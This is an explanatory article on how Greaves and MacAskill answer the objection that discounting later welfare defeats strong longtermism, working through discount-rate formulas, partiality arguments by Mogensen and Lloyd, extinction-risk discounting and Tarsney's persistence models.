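# Greaves and MacAskill's reply to the time-discounting objection to strong longtermism

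## Strong longtermism and the discounting objection

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue for it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper that the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford released in September 2019. They rewrote the paper in 2021 under the same title. The final version is a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad for Oxford University Press.

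The time-discounting objection, which has a long history in economics, holds that welfare should count for less the later it comes. Even a discount rate of 1% a year threatens the whole argument for strong longtermism, because the discount compounds. Over a thousand years, it reduces the weight of a benefit by a factor of more than 20,000. Greaves and MacAskill deny that welfare matters less because it comes later, and they admit that their argument could hardly succeed without this claim.

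### The thesis and the comparison behind it

The view comes in two versions. The axiological version concerns how good our options are, and the deontic version concerns what we ought to do. Discounting bears first on the axiological version, since Greaves and MacAskill build their case for the deontic one on top of it. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill gave the axiological thesis two clauses. In the most important decisions that people face today:

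- (i) any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future;
- (ii) any option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything after a chosen date, and they suggest 100 years from the decision. The near future is the time before that date. If clause (i) holds, a decision-maker can find the good options by looking at far-future effects first. If clause (ii) holds, most of the value of those options lies in the far future. An option could satisfy one clause and fail the other, for instance by being the best available for the far future but doing most of its good within 100 years. In 2019 they had no equivalent of clause (ii) and claimed only that, in a wide class of decisions, the best option belongs to a fairly small set with the best long-run effects.

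The important decisions Greaves and MacAskill have in mind are those of a society or a donor free to spend money on any cause, and of a person choosing a career. The thesis concerns the value of options given what people know when they decide. For most of the paper this means expected value, the average of an option's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For convenience, they assume that value is the sum of everyone's welfare.

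To support the thesis, Greaves and MacAskill compare the good that money can do in the near future with the good it can do in the far future. Their near-future estimate is based on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on what $100 can do in the near future. They grant that more speculative spending might do more good, and they leave out the suffering of farmed animals, but they think that even a much higher figure would not change the result.

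The far-future benefits depend on the expected number of future lives. This number is an average, so a small chance of an enormous future can raise it far more than a large chance of no future lowers it. A 50% chance that nobody will live after us only halves the figure, but a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years, in place of ten billion a century for one million years, multiplies it by a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill therefore regard 10^24 as the lowest reasonable estimate once space settlement and conscious computer programs are given some probability. They also use two lower estimates for readers who distrust such scenarios. The table shows all three, with what $100 would achieve on each if society spent it on strengthening healthcare systems against pandemics or on finding the remaining large asteroids.

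| Estimate | Expected future lives | What it corresponds to | Lives per $100, pandemics | Lives per $100, asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10^24 | Some credence in space settlement and digital minds | 200 million | 300,000 |
| Low | 10^18 | A one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans fill the Solar System | 200 | 0.3 |
| Restricted | 10^14 | Ten billion people a century, on Earth only, for a million years | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

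In *Summary*, a short account of the 2021 paper, Thornley reaches the lowest figure, 10^14, in a different way, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, again with ten billion lives a century.

With numbers this large, tiny reductions in extinction risk are very valuable. If 10^14 people are still to come, an action that lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. On the main estimate, it is worth ten quadrillion. But on the restricted estimate, spending to reduce pandemic risk saves slightly fewer than the 0.025 lives that bednets save, and asteroid detection saves far fewer. Of the future-focused projects whose cost-effectiveness Greaves and MacAskill estimate, only work on the risks of advanced AI still saves more lives than bednets on this estimate.

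Every figure in the table gives a life half a million years from now the same weight as a life today.

### What goes into a discount rate

Governments do not usually give equal weight to costs and benefits at different dates. When they decide whether a public project is worth its price, they apply a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which they discount future consumption. Economists commonly derive it from a formula that the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928, and which Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, takes as the starting point for a study of the ethics of discounting:

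r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, the lowest riskless return at which a project justifies the consumption that people give up for it now. The yearly growth of consumption per head is g, and η measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If η is 1, someone with twice the income gains half as much welfare from one more dollar. The product ηg therefore accounts for growing wealth. The pure rate of time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which welfare itself gets less weight only because it comes later.

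Someone might discount the benefits of a sea wall that will protect a town in 2200 for three different reasons. The townspeople may be much richer than we are, so a dollar of averted damage would add less to their welfare. The benefit may also never arrive, because the wall could collapse or the town could empty before then. The third reason, and the only one that is pure time preference, is the view that welfare in 2200 matters less than equal welfare today simply because 2200 is later.

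The allowance for wealth alone can be large. Nordhaus (2006) points out in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that, at the growth rate in the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, consumption per head would rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200. With η at 1, a dollar would then do about a twelfth of the good it does now because people would need it less, even if their welfare counts as much as ours.

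Ramsey's formula has no separate term for risk, and some economists include it in δ, which makes published values of δ awkward to compare. The best-known case is the dispute between William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, and Nicholas Stern, the chief author of the *Review*. Mogensen gives Nordhaus's δ as 1.5% and Stern's as 0.1%. But Stern rejects pure time preference as ethically indefensible, and his 0.1% represents only the yearly chance of human extinction, so his rate of pure time preference is strictly zero. Nordhaus's value has also varied from model to model. In the 2006 paper, which confusingly calls δ "the social discount rate", it starts at 3% and falls to about 1% over 300 years. Greaves's survey of the debate, *Discounting for climate change*, lists Nordhaus's 2008 value as 1%.

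Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over long periods because the weight of a benefit falls exponentially with its distance in time. At 1.5% a year, welfare a century from now has 22% of the weight of welfare today, and welfare five centuries from now has about one part in 1,800. At 0.1%, the weights are 90% and 61%.

Nordhaus tested how much the choice mattered by running DICE, a model that links the economy to the climate, with different settings. With δ starting at 3%, the best carbon price for 2005 was $17.12 a ton. Changing only δ, to 0.1%, raised the price to $159. When Nordhaus kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, so that the model again fitted observed saving and returns on capital, the price fell to $19.55. In climate policy, then, one can treat all generations equally and still discount future consumption heavily, because later generations will be rich.

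Discounting by the growth term, ηg, is of little use against strong longtermism. The term corrects for converting consumption into welfare, but Greaves and MacAskill already count future lives and the welfare in them, so there is nothing to correct. A critic who wants to give the far future less weight must either argue that our efforts will probably not affect it or defend a positive rate of pure time preference, δ.

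### The objection in numbers

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill worked out the effect of discounting future welfare at a positive rate, δ. They set δ at 1% a year and assumed a future certain to last forever, with constant population and average welfare.

Let one unit be the welfare of one year at full weight. Welfare that comes t years from now has a weight of e^(-0.01t), so the first century adds up to

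(1 - e^(-1)) / 0.01 = 63.2 units,

and all the time after it, without end, adds up to

e^(-1) / 0.01 = 36.8 units.

The whole infinite future is worth 100 units. The far future, meaning everything after the first century, makes up 37% of that total and is worth about 58% as much as the first century. Greaves and MacAskill mistakenly wrote that it is worth only "about one third" as much, probably because they used the far future's share of the total instead of its ratio to the first century. Their conclusion still holds, because even an endless far future is worth less than the first century, whereas strong longtermism requires the benefits after that century to be many times larger than the benefits within it.

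For any positive rate δ, the ratio of far to near value in this model is

e^(-100δ) / (1 - e^(-100δ)).

At Nordhaus's 1.5%, the far future is worth 0.29 times as much as the first century, and at 3% it is worth 0.05 times as much. The two periods are worth the same at about 0.7% a year. Below that rate the far future is worth more, 1.5 times as much as the first century at 0.5% and 9.5 times as much at 0.1%. The ratio grows without limit as δ approaches zero. If a future of the same constant size lasts only 10,000 centuries, as on the restricted estimate, and is not discounted, the far future is worth 9,999 times as much as the first century.

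The example compares total amounts of welfare, but the thesis is about the differences that people can make. Greaves and MacAskill remark that similar considerations apply to both. Suppose an action slightly lowers the chance that humanity dies out next year. In expectation, it adds a small fraction of all the welfare from then on, in both the near and the far future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, well over half of that gain falls within the first century, so the action fails clause (ii), however cheap and effective it is. It could still satisfy clause (i), since the same action can be the best for both periods. But defending it on those terms would mostly mean appealing to the interests of people alive now and their children and grandchildren, whereas the word "longtermism" suggests a concern for later generations.

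The assumption of constant welfare matters because growth in total welfare offsets the discounting, so the rate in the formula becomes δ minus the growth rate. One scenario in the 2021 paper is a Solar System full of digital minds, with 10^23 lives a century. Starting from today's ten billion a century, growth of 1% a year would reach that number in about 3,000 years. Throughout that time a 1% discount rate would cancel the growth, and the far future would outweigh the first century by about 30 to 1. So a modest δ does not defeat strong longtermism in every scenario. This result is fragile, though, because with the same growth and a 2% discount rate the ratio falls back to 0.58, and no population can keep growing exponentially for the millions of years that contain most of the lives in the large estimates.

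Greaves and MacAskill reply that the discount rate is zero. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that how much an event matters morally does not depend on when it happens. Greaves and MacAskill do not argue that their thesis would survive a positive rate. In 2019 they wrote that their argument "would not get off the ground" if we accepted one. In 2021 they left out the worked example and called a zero rate "near-essential", although they describe the argument as fairly robust to most other changes in moral outlook.

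## Should later welfare count for less?

In the first version of their paper, in 2019, Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the future is vast and that consequences matter equally whenever they occur. They called a zero rate of pure time preference "fairly uncontroversial" and wrote that they knew of no moral philosophers, and few theoretical economists, who would defend any other. In the 2021 version they moved the point to a section on how well their argument holds up under different moral views, and they acknowledged an exception in a footnote. On some plausible accounts of partiality (giving extra weight to people with whom one has a special relationship), our contemporaries count for more than people in the far future. The footnote cites Mogensen, whose defence of a positive rate also appeared in 2019.

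In both versions Greaves and MacAskill mostly appeal to agreement. In 2021 they described the consensus as "almost universal among moral philosophers" and "reasonably widespread among economists", and listed thirteen works in a footnote, from Henry Sidgwick in 1890 to Christian Gollier in 2013. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, another chapter of the Oxford volume, Barrett and Schmidt refer readers to that footnote.

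The claim about philosophers is sound. Toby Ord, who usually assumes a zero rate himself, reports that philosophers almost uniformly favour one and regard a bias towards the present as unfair. Lloyd (2021) defends the opposite view in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, but concedes that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss it. The agreement extends well beyond utilitarians. John Rawls, their best-known twentieth-century critic, saw no grounds for discounting future welfare on the basis of pure time preference.

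In 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of economists with expertise in social discounting. Only 38% agreed with what Greaves and MacAskill call the "Ramsey-Stern view", a rate between zero and 0.1% a year. The median rate among the rest was 1%, so roughly three in ten of all the experts chose a rate at least that high. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, the first century outweighs everything after it at a rate of 1%.

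Economists who set δ above zero may not all think that later welfare matters less. Some, like Stern, use δ to allow for the risk of extinction. Others set it by the time preference that people reveal when they save and borrow, whatever its moral merits. Beard and Kaczmarek call this approach positivist in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. But the 38% who favor a zero rate are still a minority, so their view supports that rate much less than Greaves and MacAskill suggest, and the rate needs a separate argument.

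### The argument from impartiality

In a classic verdict from 1928, Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The economist Arthur Pigou also thought that we discount the future because we picture it badly. Ramsey may not have been quite so sure in private. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage in which he says that he sees the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, and that the eventual death of everything has a present value of "almost nothing".

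The political philosopher Simon Caney gives the reason for this verdict. We may give one person's interests more weight than another's if the two differ in some morally relevant way, such as need or desert. Being born in 2200 does not make anyone less deserving or their pain less urgent, so it would be arbitrary to count them for less because of it, just as it is arbitrary to do so because of race, gender or class. Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka compare time with space. We do not think that a stranger's suffering matters less the further away it happens, and Kavka asks why location in time should be any different. The argument does not affect the allowances for wealth and risk, because neither depends on the date itself.

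### Discounting for kinship

Mogensen thinks Caney's argument is invalid. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he does not believe that other people have lower moral status or that everyone else should put her first. His reasons are agent-relative, meaning they depend on how the person acting is related to the person affected. Caney rules out only agent-neutral reasons, which are the same for everyone. We could therefore be justified in caring less about distant generations without thinking their welfare is worth less.

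Kinship is the obvious candidate for such a reason. The next generation are our children, or our nephews and nieces, and common-sense morality allows or requires us to favour them strongly. We may also favour our grandchildren, though less, and later descendants less still. Parfit briefly considered this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and made two objections.

One of Parfit's objections is that kinship cannot excuse inflicting grave harm. Mogensen answers that relationships do affect the ethics of harm. Most people would find it much harder to justify diverting a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger, even to save five lives. Parfit's other, more important objection is that partiality only adds to the concern we owe everyone. The addition can shrink to nothing as kinship fades, but the basic concern remains, so we should never count a remote descendant for less than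 a stranger alive today. A constant discount rate eventually breaks this rule, so the rate has to fall towards zero.

Mogensen accepts a discount rate that falls over time. Many economists dislike a falling rate because the plan that looks best today can look worse later, even if nobody has learned anything new. Mogensen replies that it is reasonable to demand consistency over time from one person but not from a society, because its later members have different relatives and loyalties.

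He also argues that kinship can justify only a small discount. At a constant 1.5% a year, one person's welfare now would count for as much as the equal welfare of 1,710 people in 500 years. Anyone who accepted that weighting because of kinship would also have to put one of their own kin above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty.

Kinship also normally gives a citizen of a rich country no reason to prefer the present inhabitants of a poor country to its future ones, since the citizen is no more closely related to the present ones. Mogensen responds by considering what humanity now has reason to do together. Suppose one mother's son, another mother's daughter and a stranger to both are drowning, and the two mothers can save exactly two of them, but only by acting together. Neither mother has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together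 they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, everyone now alive may together have reason to favour the next generation over later ones, since all future people will be descendants of the present generation as a whole.

From this collective point of view there are no living strangers, but there could have been, a point Mogensen credits to Alex Dietz. We might have discovered humans on another planet, for example, and we can ask how much we would favour ourselves over them. The limit therefore still applies, and Mogensen concludes that the weight of future welfare should plausibly never fall below 1/500.

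### The missiles in the bunker

Lloyd goes further than Mogensen and argues that nearness in time matters in itself. On this view, which Lloyd calls Robust Temporalism, nearness always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and can make it wrong to save the larger number of people.

Lloyd imagines someone who will spend the rest of her life inside a military bunker with two armed missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The other will destroy a town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. She can deactivate only one. Many of the people Lloyd has discussed the case with think she should save the 5,000. Lloyd argues that weak imagination does not explain this judgment well, because 5,000 strangers today are no easier to picture than 6,000 similar strangers later.

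The case supports less than it seems to. A discount rate of 0.26% a year is enough to make 6,000 lives in seventy years count the same as 5,000 now. At that rate, with a constant population and an endless future, all the welfare after the first century would still count for over three times as much as the welfare during it. Seventy years would also give somebody else time to disarm the missile or move the town. The case rules this out, but the possibility may still influence people's intuitions.

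Critics of discounting often cite a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick as evidence that most people reject it. In the survey, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. And 80% preferred a policy that saves 100 lives in each of three generations to one that saves 300 in the present generation and none later. But Lloyd argues that calling two deaths equally bad is a judgment about outcomes, so a person can make it and still believe that we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier death. Lloyd also suggests that the choice of policy may reflect a preference for equality between generations.

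Two of Frederick's other questions point the other way:

- Asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 lives this year, the median respondent said 324. That implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year.
- A narrow majority, 54%, preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second programme saves ten more lives. If time preference alone explains the choice, it implies a rate above 0.8%.

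Frederick doubted that these answers were robust. Respondents may infer from being asked that they ought to discount, and they may not believe that a programme will save lives a century later. The survey undermines the claim that ordinary people firmly oppose discounting, but it is poor evidence that they favour it.

Lloyd also tries to explain why distance in time should matter when distance in space does not. Each of us has what Lloyd calls a region of moral concern, which contains every event we can still influence. The woman in the bunker shares nearly all of these events with the people of the first town five days later. By the time the second missile fires, seventy years of them will be in the past, where the people it threatens cannot influence them. Lloyd suggests that sharing the burden of concern for the same events creates a special obligation, somewhat as friendship does. Distance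 in space makes no difference because the woman's region overlaps equally with those of any two people she could save at the same later moment.

Lloyd's argument is ingenious but underdeveloped. Lloyd admits that the degree of overlap has not yet been defined. The argument also gives no priority to beings who are not moral agents, since they have no duties and therefore no region of moral concern. If small children are not moral agents, the argument implies that a child in danger of malaria today has no stronger claim on us than a child in danger a million years from now.

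### How low the weight would have to fall

Lloyd does not defend a constant rate either, because under any constant rate, however small, saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people far enough in the future. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible and concludes that the weight of later welfare must level off somewhere above zero, because we have a general duty to save anyone at all, and nearness only adds to that duty.

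So our priorities can change merely because time passes, and Lloyd accepts this too. For example, a man setting up a charitable foundation might be married to an archaeologist and learn from a reliable oracle that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. He would have some reason to bind the foundation to his present wife's museum now, even though he knows he will one day have reason to spend the money on cancer research.

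The levelling off matters a great deal for strong longtermism. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, a life half a million years from now has a weight of about 10^-2171, which is too small for any proposed number of future lives to offset. With a floor of 1/1000, the 10^14 lives of the restricted estimate would still count as much as 10^11 present lives.

Greaves and MacAskill rely on this difference when they write that partiality is unlikely to justify enough discounting to undermine their argument. They cite the last section of Mogensen's paper, which supports them: he writes that concern for a large enough future population could still dominate our decisions. But the floor of 1/500 is his judgement of what is plausible, and he does not derive it. In the same section he says that common sense permits parents to weight their own child's welfare at hundreds or thousands of times that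 of unrelated children in poor countries, and a weight in the thousands would allow a floor below 1/500.

The last column of the table shows how low the weight on future lives would have to be for $100 of bednets to do as much good as $100 of other spending. This weight depends on the number of future lives and on the project. It equals the 0.025 lives that the bednets save divided by the number of future lives that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to the other spending.

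| Spending | Estimate of future lives | Lives per $100 | Weight at which bednets do as much good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Main | 200 million | 1 in 8 billion |
| Asteroids | Main | 300,000 | 1 in 12 million |
| Pandemics | Low | 200 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Advanced AI | Restricted | 100 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Asteroids | Low | 0.3 | 1 in 12 |

A floor of either 1/500 or 1/1000 would reverse only the last of these comparisons, but the margins become modest on the two smaller estimates. On the restricted estimate, work on AI would do four times as much good as bednets with a floor of 1/1000, but less good than bednets with a floor of 1/5000.

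Lloyd reaches the opposite conclusion from similar arithmetic. A donor with $3,500 can save one life with bednets. At the lowest published cost of reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology, $0.10 per year of life or $7 for a life of 70 years, the same money adds 500 future lives. A floor somewhat below 1/500 would favour the bednets, and Lloyd finds such a floor reasonable. But at that cost, $100 adds only about 14 future lives, compared with 200 on Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of the size of the future and 200 million on their main estimate. The dispute is therefore mostly about the size of the future. Partiality could defeat the argument for a reader who is cautious about that size, but is unlikely to for someone who accepts the main estimate.

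### What the present generation would have to bear

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a zero discount rate on welfare would require the present generation to sacrifice too much. An investment that pays a small return forever benefits an unlimited number of later people, and if they all count equally, almost any sacrifice now seems worthwhile. Arrow calculated that the present generation would have to save at least two thirds of its income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain".

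Ramsey's formula shows where such a figure comes from. With δ at zero it becomes r = ηg. Suppose that an economy grows only by reinvesting a share s of its income at the return r. Then g = sr, and the best saving rate is

s = 1/η.

If η is 1.5, the savings rate is two thirds. If η is 3, so that extra consumption loses value faster as people grow richer, the rate is one third. Technical progress also weakens the case for saving, since it makes later generations richer whether we save or not. Mogensen mentions both replies, and neither requires time preference. He does not think kinship answers Arrow's objection, because if the weight on later welfare never falls below 1/500, we could still have to sacrifice a great deal for a large future. He adds that perhaps we should accept this.

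Arrow's objection also doesn't justify discounting. If no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for others, we can state that directly as a limit on sacrifice. A discount rate would reduce the weight of later people's welfare even where helping them required almost no sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill allow that there may be such a limit, but they think it implausible that society is anywhere near it.

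Beard and Kaczmarek make a different argument, about who should bear the burden of helping the poor. Nobody in the future can affect us, so only people alive today can help today's poor. We can help the poor of 2200, but so can their rich contemporaries. In a world that keeps getting richer, it seems fair that each generation should look after its own. Wealthy Victorians would have had to sacrifice a lot to help people who are poor now, while a modern billionaire could do the same with little sacrifice. Parfit had objected that some future people may be no better off than we are, and that the wealth of their contemporaries is no reason to discount their welfare. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that it is those contemporaries who should help.

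This argument has some force when applied to poverty, but it does not extend to losses that later people cannot repair. If humanity dies out this century, nobody will be alive in 2200 to repair the loss. Only people alive before the disaster can prevent it, so the same reasoning gives us a special responsibility for humanity's survival. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves doubt that a preference for present welfare weakens the case for reducing extinction risks.

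### From what is good to what we ought to do

Partiality is a stronger objection to the deontic version of strong longtermism than to the axiological one. A mother who rescues her own child instead of two strangers can agree that the outcome would have been better if she had saved the strangers, and still deny that she ought to have saved them. Someone could likewise accept that the best options do most of their good in the far future, yet hold that we owe more to people alive now.

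Greaves and MacAskill try to get from the axiological version to the deontic one with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. It concerns two familiar limits on the pursuit of the good. Side-constraints forbid certain acts, such as torture, even for a good end. Prerogatives permit people to favour themselves and those close to them. The argument has two premises:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraints apply and the prerogatives involved are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
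2. The most important decisions that people face today are like this.

Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise with the example of wartime, which plausibly overrides people's ordinary freedom to consume luxuries, live with their families or avoid danger. They allow that some permissions may be absolute, perhaps including one to save the life of one's own child. To support the second premise, they consider someone who has already decided how much to give away, or who is choosing between two careers that both do good. Such a person can favour the far future without breaking a side-constraint or making an extreme sacrifice. They base their claim that the stakes are high on their main and low estimates and do not extend it to the restricted one.

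This argument deals reasonably well with partiality as a permission, which is how Mogensen sees most of it. A parent may buy an expensive present for a child, or may buy a cheaper one and give the difference to charity. Mogensen thinks that morality also requires some partiality, but much less than it permits. The argument fits Lloyd's view badly, because Lloyd holds that we have a stronger duty to people who are close to us in time, not just a prerogative that high stakes can override. Greaves and MacAskill would have to show that the duty to far-future people is stronger in total, even though each of them counts for less. That is easy on their main estimate, but on the restricted estimate it depends on the exact floor.

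Greaves and MacAskill also reply to philosophers who refuse to add up tiny benefits to very many people. Reducing the risk of extinction improves each future person's prospects by a tiny amount, while a bednet may save a child's life. They compare this to a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote. The expected benefit to any one other person is tiny, yet in at least some such cases the person deciding clearly ought to act. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and that a choice between the near and the far future may differ in that respect.

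## How the argument deals with uncertainty about the future

The further off a benefit is, the less sure we can be that it will arrive, because humanity may have died out by then or the effects of our actions may have faded. Someone who gives later welfare full weight might still want to discount it for this reason. Greaves and MacAskill did not set a discount rate for this uncertainty in 2019 or 2021. In 2019 they wrote that all consequences matter equally once we control for how predictable they are. They control for this by weighting each consequence by its probability, so an effect that will probably never happen adds little to an option's expected value.

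Expected value already accounts for the chance that civilisation ends, so a separate discount for that chance would count it twice. Suppose that a project will save 1,000 lives a century from now if civilisation still exists, and that civilisation has a 0.1% chance of ending each year. Civilisation then has about a 90.5% chance of lasting the century, so the project saves about 905 lives in expectation. Discounting those 905 lives by another 0.1% a year for the same risk would leave about 819.

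In the 2021 paper, the nearest thing to an exception is a footnote about a fund that would save money for later work on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill grant that a future government might misuse the fund. They estimate that even a 90% chance of misuse within a century comes to only about 2% a year, which is less than the investments would probably earn. They think even 2% is too high, because it would have given Texas's Permanent School Fund, founded in 1854, only one chance in thirty of lasting until now. But the 2% is the annual probability that one kind of project fails, and it does not lower the value of anyone's welfare.

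Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference (δ) would defeat the argument. The argument can survive uncertainty about the future, but only if the probabilities are favourable enough, because a constant risk of extinction reduces the weight of future benefits in the same way as δ.

### Background risk as a discount rate

Background risk is the yearly chance that civilisation ends from causes the decision does not affect. If that chance is constant at h, civilisation survives for t years with probability e^(-ht). Someone with a pure rate of time preference of h gives the same weight to welfare t years away. A planner with no pure time preference who accounts for this risk will therefore value the future just as that person would.

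Stern's 0.1% is a rate of this kind. The idea is older than Stern. Beard and Kaczmarek report that John Maynard Keynes suggested it to Ramsey. They also point out that if 0.1% were the true figure today, people would be more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash.

Parfit wanted to include the risk of extinction directly in the expected costs and benefits rather than in the discount rate. Beard and Kaczmarek consider the disagreement largely verbal, because both methods give the same answer. But they add that a risk-averse planner might reasonably choose a discount rate higher than the actual probability of extinction. The extra discount would reflect the planner's attitude to risk and could not be justified by the evidence about extinction.

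At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation would last 1/0.001 = 1,000 years on average. With ten billion lives a century, or 10^8 a year, that makes 10^11 expected future lives, a thousandth of the restricted estimate. Matching that estimate would require a constant risk of one in a million a year.

### When the risk itself is uncertain

Nobody knows the true background risk. Suppose that we are 99% confident that it is 0.1% a year and give the remaining 1% to a much safer world, where it is 0.0001%. Expected survival is then

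0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years,

or about 1.1 × 10^12 lives. The 1% credence has multiplied the expected future by eleven. Averaging the two risks first would hide this, because the average is 0.099% a year, which corresponds to an expected survival of only 1,010 years.

The next table shows how the chance of survival changes over time, and the constant yearly risk that would produce the same chance.

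| Years from now | Survival if the risk is certainly 0.1% | Survival with 1% credence in the safer world | Equivalent constant risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% | 0.099% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 0.098% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 0.99% | 0.046% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 0.90% | 0.0047% |

The effective discount rate halves between the first century and the ten-thousandth year, although neither of the two possible levels of risk changes. The rate falls because the longer civilisation survives, the more likely it is that the lower level is the true one. If civilisation still exists in 10,000 years, the odds are better than 99 to 1 that it faced the lower risk throughout.

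In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when future interest rates are uncertain, one should average the weights that the possible rates give to future benefits. The further ahead one looks, the closer the discount rate implied by this average gets to the lowest possible rate. Barrett and Schmidt cite his work as an argument for a discount rate too low to threaten longtermism.

The same averaging might even apply to pure time preference. Someone 99% sure that δ is 1% a year and 1% sure that it is zero would, on average, never give future welfare less than 1/100 of its full weight, a higher floor than Mogensen's 1/500. But this treats doubt about a moral principle like doubt about a fact. Tarsney (2022) notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that doing so is controversial, since even a slight credence in a theory with astronomical stakes could then outweigh every other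 moral view.

### Risks that the decision changes

Only background extinction risk, which our choices don't affect, can serve as a discount rate. Suppose humanity faces a constant extinction risk of 0.2% a year, half of it from pandemics, and a programme would permanently eliminate the pandemic risk. Expected survival would rise from 500 years to 1,000, a gain of 5 × 10^10 lives. An analyst who discounted both futures at 0.2% would find 500 years' worth of welfare in each and conclude that the programme achieved nothing. Beard and Kaczmarek, following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, therefore say that when an extinction risk arises from our own actions, we should count all the welfare that extinction would destroy.

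### Whether the effects wash out

Even if civilisation survives, what we do now may make no lasting difference to it. Greaves and MacAskill use "washing-out hypothesis" for the claim that the expected effects of our actions fade so fast that near-future effects outweigh later ones. The actual effects may last much longer, since even a shopping trip may change who is alive in a thousand years by altering when people meet and have children. But we have no idea whether the change will be for better or worse, so the good and bad possibilities roughly cancel out in expectation.

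Greaves and MacAskill accept that the hypothesis is true of some decisions. To show that it is not true of all, they picture history as a path through the set of all possible conditions of the world. Some regions of this set are persistent states: once the world enters one, we should expect it to stay there for an extremely long time. An action will have lasting expected effects if

- there are at least two persistent states, and one is much better than the other;
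- the world might settle into either of them in the foreseeable future;
- the action changes the probability that it ends up in the better one.

Human extinction is the clearest example of an outcome that would persist, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Rule by an AI that has taken over the world might be another. Greaves and MacAskill add that society could fund research into better ways to improve the far future, or save its money until one appears. A critic would therefore have to show that no option available now or later has a worthwhile effect on the far future.

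The argument's weak point is that preventing extinction has lasting effects only if survival, like extinction, is a persistent state. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would survive for another 1,000 years on average. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that humanity can expect at least another 87,000 years, but this covers only natural causes of extinction. Our species' 200,000-year record provides little evidence about the risk from engineered viruses or other dangers that did not exist for most of that time.

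### Tarsney's models

Tarsney asks how persistent survival has to be for the argument to work. In his main example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on preventing extinction, which raises the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years by 2 × 10^-14. Tarsney deliberately sets this probability low. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for 1,000 years, it would improve its chances by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that work.

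The benefit of surviving the first 1,000 years lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether we survived them. Such an event could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway, or the arrival of a replacement, such as another intelligent species that evolves after our extinction. If these events occur at a constant yearly rate r, the expected benefit in year t is multiplied by e^(-rt), just as welfare is under a constant discount rate.

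In Tarsney's steady-state model, people stay on Earth and enjoy a total of six billion years of healthy life every year. The expected gain from the $1 million is 2 × 10^-14 × 6 × 10^9, or 0.00012 healthy years, for each year that the difference lasts. The difference would have to last about 83 million years for the gain to match that of the public health programmes. In the cubic growth model, people begin to settle other stars in 1,000 years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they can reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and each star supports 300 million people on average.

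The table gives the value of preventing extinction as a multiple of the value of public health, so 1 means the two are equally good.

| Nullifying events per year | Earth only | With space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.000001% | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

The break-even rate is about 0.0135% a year with space settlement and 0.0000012% without it. At 0.1% a year, public health is much the better option in both models. An Earth-bound civilisation would need a level of safety that Tarsney considers very hard to reach, partly because the chance that another intelligent species evolves may alone exceed the break-even rate.

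These thresholds depend heavily on how much the money is assumed to reduce the risk of extinction. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for pandemic spending imply that $1 million lowers the risk by nearly 2 × 10^-12, about 90 times Tarsney's figure. This raises the Earth-only threshold to about one in a million a year. Tarsney also considers a reduction of 10^-10 together with a Solar System that holds a hundred times as much welfare as Earth does today. Under those assumptions, even 0.6% a year is low enough.

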